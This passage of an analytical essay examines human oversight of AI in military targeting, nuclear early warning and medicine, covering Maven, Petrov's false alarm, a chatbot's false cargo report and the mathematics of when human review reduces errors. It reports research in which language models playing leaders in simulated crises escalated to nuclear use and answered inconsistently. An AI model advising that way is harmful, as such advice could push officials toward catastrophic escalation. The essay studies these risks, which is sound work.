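CNN also reported that the military had not ordered a standard review, in which DIA analysts go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence after a strike. A US official said the independent investigation replaced it, but CNN's sources said both could have happened at once. They also said CENTCOM had restricted access to interviews that might help other commanders avoid the same mistake.

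The military changed its targeting methods without waiting for publication. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more information from public sources, and CENTCOM has tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

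More AI could help remedy over-reliance on AI. Software can compare every entry with recent images and public maps, which nobody seems to have done effectively for Minab. Suppose 10 of 1,000 entries are wrong, and the software flags 8 of those along with 50 that are fine. At half an hour per target, reviewers can check the 58 flagged entries in 29 hours, while the whole list would take 500.

If the software replaces a glance at an old entry, it could prevent up to eight mistaken strikes. But if it replaces a full human review that would have caught nine of the ten errors, relying on the flags would double the number that get through, from one to two. Those two would also be hard to notice, because the targets would seem to have passed a check.

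Maven still can't correct the official database, so an error found in one operation could return in the next unless a person updates the entry. Commanders can also bypass a new flag for expediency, as they reportedly bypassed the old warnings.

### Could these tools reduce civilian harm?

Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Better information could prevent some of these. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake at Minab, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search might have revealed the school. The IDF uses a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to suggest buildings and other objects for its analysts to investigate. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the military says the system helps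 reduce civilian casualties, while critics call it unproven at best.

Software could also give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If Maven halved the gathering time, analysts could spend about 17 times as long on analysis without working longer hours.

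Commanders can also use the time that software saves to strike more targets. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. Most people in the larger cell may have been moving data around, but it had far more people who could notice that something was wrong.

Suppose a military carries out 100 strikes a day and one in 100 hits a misidentified target, so it makes one mistake a day. If new software halves the error rate but allows 1,000 strikes a day, there will be five mistakes a day. If the military would eventually have struck the same sites anyway, the software would halve the total number of mistakes. But if the military strikes many sites it would otherwise have left alone, more civilians could die even though each strike is less likely to be a mistake.

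Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process leading to a strike and AI that controls it. This distinction is useful for rules about formal authority, but it leaves out cases in which a person approves a strike based on information they have no practical way to question. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

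Armed forces have published little that would settle whether these tools save civilians. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current tests of AI models don't adequately assess how people use the models under stress or whether they rely on them too much. Evidence from real strikes is also poor. Airwars reports that in 2024 CENTCOM's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify the targets of particular US air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that the Pentagon later admitted those strikes had caused one civilian casualty. But when asked about civilian deaths in Iraq from reported AI-enabled strikes that year, the Pentagon said it couldn't determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press. Unless the military records which strikes involved AI, nobody can compare their error rate with that of other strikes.

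## Does a human decision to attack mean much when machines supply the warning?

A commander with doubts about a warehouse can usually leave it off the day's target list until a newer image arrives. Officers who watch for nuclear attack can't wait, because a missile can cross from the United States to Russia in about half an hour. They also can't look for themselves, because almost everything they know about an attack comes from satellites, radars and the software that interprets their data.

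On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a Soviet control centre near Moscow. The centre received data from Oko, a new satellite network designed to detect the infrared glow of missile exhaust. Relations with the United States were very bad. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

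Shortly after midnight, Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. It rated the warning's reliability as "highest". Procedure required Petrov to pass the warning up the chain of command at once. Only the country's leaders could decide to retaliate, but they would have had very little time to question what he sent them.

Petrov judged the warning false. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would leave the Soviet Union able to hit back. He also didn't fully trust the new system, and no other evidence of an attack arrived. Ground radars showed nothing, although they could detect missiles only once they had risen above the horizon, several minutes after launch. By his own account, he put the odds that the attack was real at about even.

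Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors, but Petrov recalled phoning headquarters to report a malfunction. In both versions, he didn't pass the warning on as genuine. Oko had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile exhaust.

### How likely is an attack when the alarm sounds?

Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000. The warning system detects 99% of attacks, but also gives a false alarm on 1% of the nights without one. These figures are invented. In a million such nights there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also sound on 9,999 of the 999,900 quiet nights. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

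99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

The answer depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If the chance were 1 in 100, perhaps because of a severe crisis, the same alarm would raise it to 50%.

A second sensor can help a great deal. If a radar as accurate as the satellites also detects missiles in the first example, the chance of an attack rises from 1% to about 50%. If the radar should have detected them by then and hasn't, the chance falls back to about 1 in 10,000. These figures hold only if the two sensors make their mistakes independently. The same sunlight could produce all five of the missile detections that Oko reported, so they were not five separate pieces of evidence.

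As with the ward alarms, a warning that is probably false can still justify a quick check, such as a look at the radar. But retaliating on such a warning would start a nuclear war in the 99% of cases where no attack was under way.

### Was Petrov typical?

One correct decision isn't enough to tell whether an officer used good judgement or habitually ignores the machine. People often cite Petrov's decision as a reason to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have made the same decision that night. In the example above, that officer would be right about 99% of alarms and miss every real attack.

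Petrov's decision is also weak evidence of what other officers would have done. Even if only one in ten would have dismissed the warning, there was a 10% chance that such an officer would be on duty. Petrov thought that colleagues with purely military training would have passed it on. Mosier and colleagues' simulation, in which airline pilots shut down an engine because of an unconfirmed fire message, gives some reason to believe him.

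History is also a biased sample. Payne (2026) points out in *AI Arms and Influence* that people can only study nuclear crises that ended without nuclear use, because every great-power crisis so far has ended that way. No one has seen how officers respond to a warning of a real nuclear attack either, so nobody knows how often they would wrongly dismiss one.

It isn't certain that Petrov prevented a war. If he had passed the warning on, his superiors might have noticed the same problems with it.

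### How long does a leader have?

Under a policy called *launch on warning*, a country fires its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads can destroy them on the ground. This gives its leader very little time to decide. In an illustrative case, a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Officers need 4 minutes to detect and assess the launch, 6 to reach the leader and explain the options, and 8 to send the order and fire the missiles, which leaves the leader 12 minutes. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 15 minutes or less, which would leave no time. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide.

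By the time the leader hears of the attack, software has used infrared readings to count the missiles and calculate where they will land. Officers have added their own assessment and prepared a short list of responses. The leader can't check the raw readings in six minutes, and may not know that anyone doubted them.

The leader can still judge how likely an attack was before the alarm, which the sensors can't do. As the example showed, the same alarm can mean a 1% chance of attack or a 50% chance, depending on that judgement. The leader can also ask whether a different kind of sensor has confirmed the alarm.

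The deadline is partly a policy choice. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can absorb an attack and still retaliate, so its leader doesn't have to decide before the warheads land. If the leader waits, the attack could destroy the land-based missiles and kill the leader, but waiting removes the danger of launching because of a false alarm, such as one caused by sunlight on clouds.

### The Chinese ship

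A false warning can also come from an intelligence report, where the deadline is usually longer. On 18 September 2026, CNN published Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, a report had circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises what CNN's sources said happened:

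1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
4. The military sent up aircraft, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship.
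5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the mistake and stopped the operation.

The account rests on four anonymous people, only two of whom described the preparations for boarding. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN didn't say where the ship was going. In one source's opinion, the episode "almost started a war", but China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest.

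If the account is right, people made every formal decision. An analyst issued the report, commanders prepared the operation and officials called it off. But the chatbot had a great deal of effective authority until the last step, since there would presumably have been no operation if it had answered correctly about the cargo.

Adding people to the chain wouldn't necessarily have helped. Suppose five officers each have a 50% chance of spotting the error if they examine the original intelligence independently. The chance that all five miss it is about 3%. But if all five read only the finished report, they may all miss it, because it looks like any other intelligence report.

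Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, though nobody has said publicly whether the analyst neglected evidence against the chatbot's answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident while knowing less about their sources.

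The human check worked in the end because officials went back to the evidence. They had time to do so, but a leader responding to a missile warning might not.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A chatbot that misidentifies a cargo gets a fact wrong, but governments may also ask language models what to do in a crisis. To test what models would choose, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then independently chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement.

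In 95% of the games, at least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near a battlefield. No player chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six games without one.

Players launched all-out nuclear war three times, but only one launch, by Gemini, was deliberate. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum.

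The rules also rewarded escalation. The player who took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and gaining enough won the game. Both players in one scenario read that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation", so it isn't surprising that models then used nuclear weapons. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the games can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

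The 95% figure is also a share of games, not of decisions. With two players and an average of about 16 turns, each game included roughly 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 96% of games would include at least one. The real decisions weren't independent, but the example shows that nuclear weapons can be used in nearly every game even if models choose them in a minority of decisions.

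Single questions produce much lower figures. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers to the escalation scenarios were nuclear threats or nuclear use, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

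The models' inconsistency may matter more to anyone who asks them for advice. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. An official who disliked the first answer could often get a different one by asking again. Seven of the eight models also chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, though such differences between countries may sometimes make strategic sense. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

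Earlier experiments gave similar reasons for caution. Jensen and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which most models escalated conflicts between invented countries, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. Newer models may behave differently.

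These experiments can show that a model's advice changes with the wording, the deadline or the language, but not what a president would do with that advice, because the models made the choices themselves. Measuring that would require studying how often officials change their decisions after seeing a model's advice.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to people. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans, not AI, should control that decision.

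Their statement covers the final decision but not the warnings and analysis that lead to it. Petrov never had the authority to use nuclear weapons, so a government could replace everyone in his position with software and still comply, as long as a human leader ordered the launch. The statement also wouldn't apply to the Chinese ship, since nobody was deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon.

In Shenzhen in November 2026, President Donald Trump and Xi discussed a commitment that goes beyond nuclear weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But "involved" is a weaker requirement than "in control". A person who approved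 a strike after a 20-second look would count as involved, as would everyone who prepared to board the Chinese ship.

Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks recorded the agreement. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. That sounds stricter than Bessent's version, but without an agreed text it is hard to say what either government has promised. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

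An earlier agreement may be more useful when a warning is wrong. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). US officials could have used such a channel to ask China about the ship before sending anyone to board it. A denial would have been weak evidence, since China might also deny a real shipment, but asking would have given the officials more time to check the original intelligence.

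## When does human review reduce errors?

Human review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. The officials who went back to the evidence about the Chinese ship corrected a machine's mistake, but reviewers sometimes introduce an error by rejecting a machine's right answer.

As before, *e* is the share of the aid's recommendations that are wrong and *f* the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one. Let *d* be the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong one. Review reduces errors only if

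*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

For yes-or-no recommendations, *d* equals the share of wrong recommendations that Adler and Brandt overrode. With more than two options, a doctor can replace one wrong diagnosis with another, so an override does not always correct the error.

Suppose an aid is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and the reviewer corrects 40% of those errors, or 20. If she also wrongly overrides 3% of the 950 correct recommendations (*f* = 3%), she adds about 28 errors, and the total rises from 50 to about 58. If *f* is 1%, she adds 9 or 10, and the total falls to about 40.

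The reviewer catches the same number of the software's errors either way. The difference comes entirely from cases in which the software was right, which an inquiry into a software failure would never examine.

Equivalently, *d* ÷ *f* must be greater than (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*, so the reviewer has to be more selective when the aid is more accurate.

| Aid's error rate | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to correct a wrong recommendation than to spoil a right one | Highest tolerable *f* if *d* is 40% |
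|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 13% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.04% |

### When some errors are worse than others

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Suppose an aid recommends which patients with chest pain can go home, and its only errors are sending home people who are having heart attacks. The reviewer's only errors are keeping people in hospital overnight unnecessarily. If an unnecessary night counts as one unit of harm and a missed heart attack as ten, then with *f* at 3%, review still raises the number of errors from 50 to 58 but reduces total harm from 500 units to about 328.

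Review can also reduce errors while increasing harm. Suppose the aid's only errors are unnecessary admissions, and the reviewer, who is short of beds, sometimes sends home a patient who is having a heart attack. With *f* at 1%, review reduces errors from 50 to 40 but raises harm from 50 units to about 125.

A hospital can't tell from error rates alone whether review is worthwhile. Someone also has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Saying that one kind is ten times as bad as another is a judgement about patients' lives that can't be made by testing the software.

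### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

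In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these results are mostly about human review. Where the AI alone was better than people alone, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's. Where people alone were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations.

Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so involving them raised the error rate from 27% for the AI alone to 31%. On the birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, so involving them cut the error rate from 27% to 10%. They must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes to do this. People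 who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI.

These experiments were all published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they involved people working with older systems. Results also varied greatly, and a hospital may not know in advance whether its doctors or its software will do better. Still, the pattern is some reason to expect that human review will reduce errors less as aids become more accurate than the people who check them.

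The experiments may also have given people little chance to become good reviewers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice, and never told participants the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included any conditions with such feedback.

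When people got both feedback and explanations from the AI, the human and AI together did 0.30 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, though the uncertainty range includes zero. When people got explanations but no feedback, the pair did 0.31 standard deviations worse. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain this result. But it is plausible that people need to see a machine's errors to learn when it makes them.

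Doctors were a minority of the participants in that literature. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Wrong AI advice lowered performance in nine of the ten studies that tested its effect.

Expertise had mixed effects. Nine studies found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six that it helped non-experts more, and two that it helped experts more. Experts tended to trust the advice less, which protects patients when the advice is wrong but harms them when it is right. In the test's terms, a sceptical expert may have both a higher *d* and a higher *f*.

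This evidence is newer, but much of it has the same weaknesses. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed how clinicians' use of the aid changed over time. Twelve used simulated AI, and three used language models.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Doctors who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can't anchor on the AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether this order works better. In December 2024 and January 2025, they gave 70 US doctors an hour to diagnose up to six case vignettes with a version of GPT-4. They had instructed it to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. Some doctors saw GPT-4's analysis first, while the others wrote their own answers first and could revise them after seeing it.

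Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when they saw its analysis first. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

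This looks like evidence against deciding first, and Jackson and colleagues found one other study with results in the same direction. But GPT-4 did well on these vignettes, so anything that made doctors follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. Deciding first is meant to protect against bad advice, and the researchers didn't deliberately include any. With a less accurate aid, deciding first might improve scores.

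The second opinions were still useful. They raised doctors' scores for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. In total, doctors gained 102 points and lost 13, with each case scored from 0 to 4. The AI was in effect reviewing the doctors, and by the same test its review clearly helped. No group revised its answers without AI, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

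The trial also revealed a problem with how the doctors asked for a second opinion. They pasted their own answers into GPT-4 along with the case, and these seem to have influenced its analysis, although it was told to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when GPT-4 did. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. A hospital could prevent the problem by having the software finish its analysis before receiving the doctor's answer.

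### Reminders, traffic lights and explanations

After a trial in which planted errors misled AI-trained doctors, Qazi and colleagues tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious, deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating for each recommendation. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light.

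Doctors who saw the reminder and ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed vignettes, the gain on those was about 15 points. That would be a large benefit from a simple change to the screen, but the interval is also consistent with a small benefit.

The researchers tested the reminder and the traffic light together, so the result doesn't show which worked. The traffic light had the advantage that it could point to the particular recommendations that deserved suspicion, but it would take a trial testing the two separately to show whether it helped more.

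 The reminder was the same for every case.

The ratings may also have worked unusually well because the errors were planted. ChatGPT hadn't made these mistakes, so three other models had a good chance of detecting them. Several models may share the mistakes they make on their own, and a green light on a wrong diagnosis could make doctors less likely to catch it. One study in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when that certainty was high.

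Explanations have a weaker record. Of the 13 medical studies that measured their effect on performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that neither explanations nor displays of confidence had a significant effect on average.

One reason may be that explanations often make people agree with the machine more, whether or not it is right. In the example with 1,000 cases, suppose an explanation lowers *d* from 40% to 30% and *f* from 3% to 1%. Errors fall from about 58 to about 45, even though the reviewer catches five fewer of the machine's mistakes. If those five are missed heart attacks, the hospital may still be worse off.

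### Planted errors, second readers and smaller caseloads

The planted errors that would distinguish Adler from Brandt can also measure *d*, but an organisation needs many of them. A reviewer who catches 8 of 20 planted errors has an estimated *d* of 40%, but the true figure could be from about 19% to 64%. Catching 40 of 100 would narrow the range to between 30% and 50%. To measure *f*, the organisation also needs cases in which it knows the aid was right.

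Planted errors could improve review as well as measure it, if reviewers learn immediately what they missed. Most experiments left out such feedback. None of the 45 studies in the medical review gave clinicians feedback on their performance, so those studies don't show whether it would help. Planted errors could also make reviewers suspicious of good advice, which would raise *f*. Staff would also have to remove every planted error before it reached a patient.

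Another remedy is a second reviewer. How much this helps depends on what happens when the two disagree. The table shows the errors left in the same 1,000 cases if each reviewer has a *d* of 40% and they make their mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Errors if *f* is 3% | Errors if *f* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 50 |
| One reviewer | 58 | 40 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 74 | 37 |
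| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 43 | 42 |

If reviewers often change the AI's correct answers to wrong ones, letting either of two reviewers override the AI adds many more errors, while requiring both to agree makes review reduce errors instead of adding them. If reviewers rarely make this mistake, a second reviewer makes little difference. Real reviewers won't be fully independent, especially if they see the same display, so requiring agreement will help less than it would if they were.

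The Swedish MASAI trial, in which one person instead of two read most mammograms in the AI group, shows that a second human reader isn't always necessary. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that women called back for more tests were about 19% more likely to have cancer if AI had supported their screening. The second readers' time may have been more useful on the mammograms that the software rated as high-risk.

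Limiting caseloads would give each reviewer more time. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which time limits made clinicians' unaided diagnoses worse. Clinicians with AI did as well under time limits as those who weren't rushed, because they relied on it. A hospital that overloads its reviewers may therefore see no harm until the AI is wrong.

In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrated on borderline cases. A reviewer with hundreds of medical recommendations also has to choose between checking everything and checking selectively, although no lives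 were at stake in the workshops.

Suppose a reviewer gets 300 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, 15 of them wrong. A careful check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors, while a quick look takes a minute and a half and catches 20%. If she looks quickly at everything, she catches 3 errors. If she carefully checks 96 cases chosen at random, she catches about 4. If software can pick out 96 cases that include 10 of the errors, and she checks those carefully, she catches 8. Three reviewers carefully checking 96 cases each would catch about 12, at three times the staff cost.

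### Does using an aid erode the reviewer's skill?

A reviewer's *d* may not stay at 40%. If regular use of the aid weakens the reviewer's skills, review that once reduced errors may eventually stop doing so.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

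Detection without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

The detection rate was 25.3% on days with AI. This was 2.9 points higher than on AI-free days in the same months, which suggests that the software helped. But it was 3.1 points lower than in the months before the software arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials that compare detection with and without AI over the same period will exaggerate its benefits.

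But the study was observational, and a lot else changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first. Doctors may have hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel.

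The centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier results were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

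Even if AI did cause the decline, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and focused when they worked without AI. That would still harm patients, but it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

A Norwegian follow-up weakly supports this possibility. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

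| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the doctors in their own study had stopped, so any deskilling may be temporary.

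The Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting effect. By a rough calculation, the results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors also gained many months of practice during the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues describe another study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline over three years. Again, the problem is that doctors may improve over time anyway. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring.

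People who learn with an aid from the start may never develop some skills, because the AI does the work through which they would have learned them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this *never-skilling*. It also describes *mis-skilling*, in which people learn the AI's mistakes. The Norwegian trial provides little evidence about never-skilling, since even its least experienced doctors had already performed 100 colonoscopies. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

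### What a reviewer needs

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, appointing a reviewer does not by itself make oversight effective, even where the law requires one.

Sterz and colleagues, as summarised by Faas and colleagues, propose four requirements for an overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. A tired reviewer may lack that control, and a bored one may lack that intention. For someone reviewing recommendations at work, the four requirements translate into five practical conditions.

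The reviewer needs information that helps separate right recommendations from wrong ones. If the doctor in the emergency department sees only a triage score, she has no basis for doubting one score more than another. Her overrides will be as random as Brandt's, so *d* will equal *f* and review will add errors unless the aid is wrong more than half the time. If she can also see that the man in bay 5 looks grey, she has something to compare with the score.

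The clinician also needs the skill to know what a patient's colour might mean, and the time to examine him. If she has ninety seconds, reading a longer list of the software's reasons may leave her less time to look at the patient.

The reviewer must have the power to refuse the software's decision. If the software assigns a bed and only an off-duty manager can reverse it, her *d* is close to zero however good her judgement is. The same is true of an analyst who can flag a mistake in a target database but can't stop the strike.

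Finally, the reviewer shouldn't face a penalty for rejecting a recommendation. Suppose a nurse is 80% sure that a recommended dose is wrong. If she overrides it and is mistaken, her manager will reprimand her, but if she gives the dose and it harms the patient, the manager will blame the software, so she has a personal reason to give it. Even without a reprimand, a form that takes ten minutes to reject a dose and one click to accept it will push her to accept it.

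Rewarding overrides would create the opposite problem, because reviewers would reject good advice in order to look diligent. A hospital could instead ask staff to explain a random sample of their decisions, whether or not they followed the aid, so that neither choice is easier.

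## What do law and liability require of the person who decides?

A reviewer can't correct a machine without the power to refuse its recommendations, and European law will soon require that power for many systems. The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI, which includes software for prioritising emergency calls and sorting emergency patients. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

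Under the current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies that develop high-risk systems must supply them in a form that lets overseers understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only cognitive bias the Act names.

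Being aware of the tendency to over-rely on an aid is weak protection against it. The pilots who shut down an engine over an unconfirmed fire message knew they should look for other signs, and a 20-hour course on AI didn't stop doctors from accepting planted errors. Article 14 also has no matching clause about dismissing good advice, as the Copenhagen dispatchers sometimes did.

Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the causes of automation bias don't fit the way the Act divides responsibility between developers and the organisations that use their systems. A developer can put a warning on the triage screen, but the hospital decides how many patients the doctor has to see in an hour.

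The article is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although governments can waive this for policing and border control. If each person independently catches 40% of false matches, 36% will get past both, whereas 60% would get past one person. The Act doesn't require a second person for triage or emergency calls.

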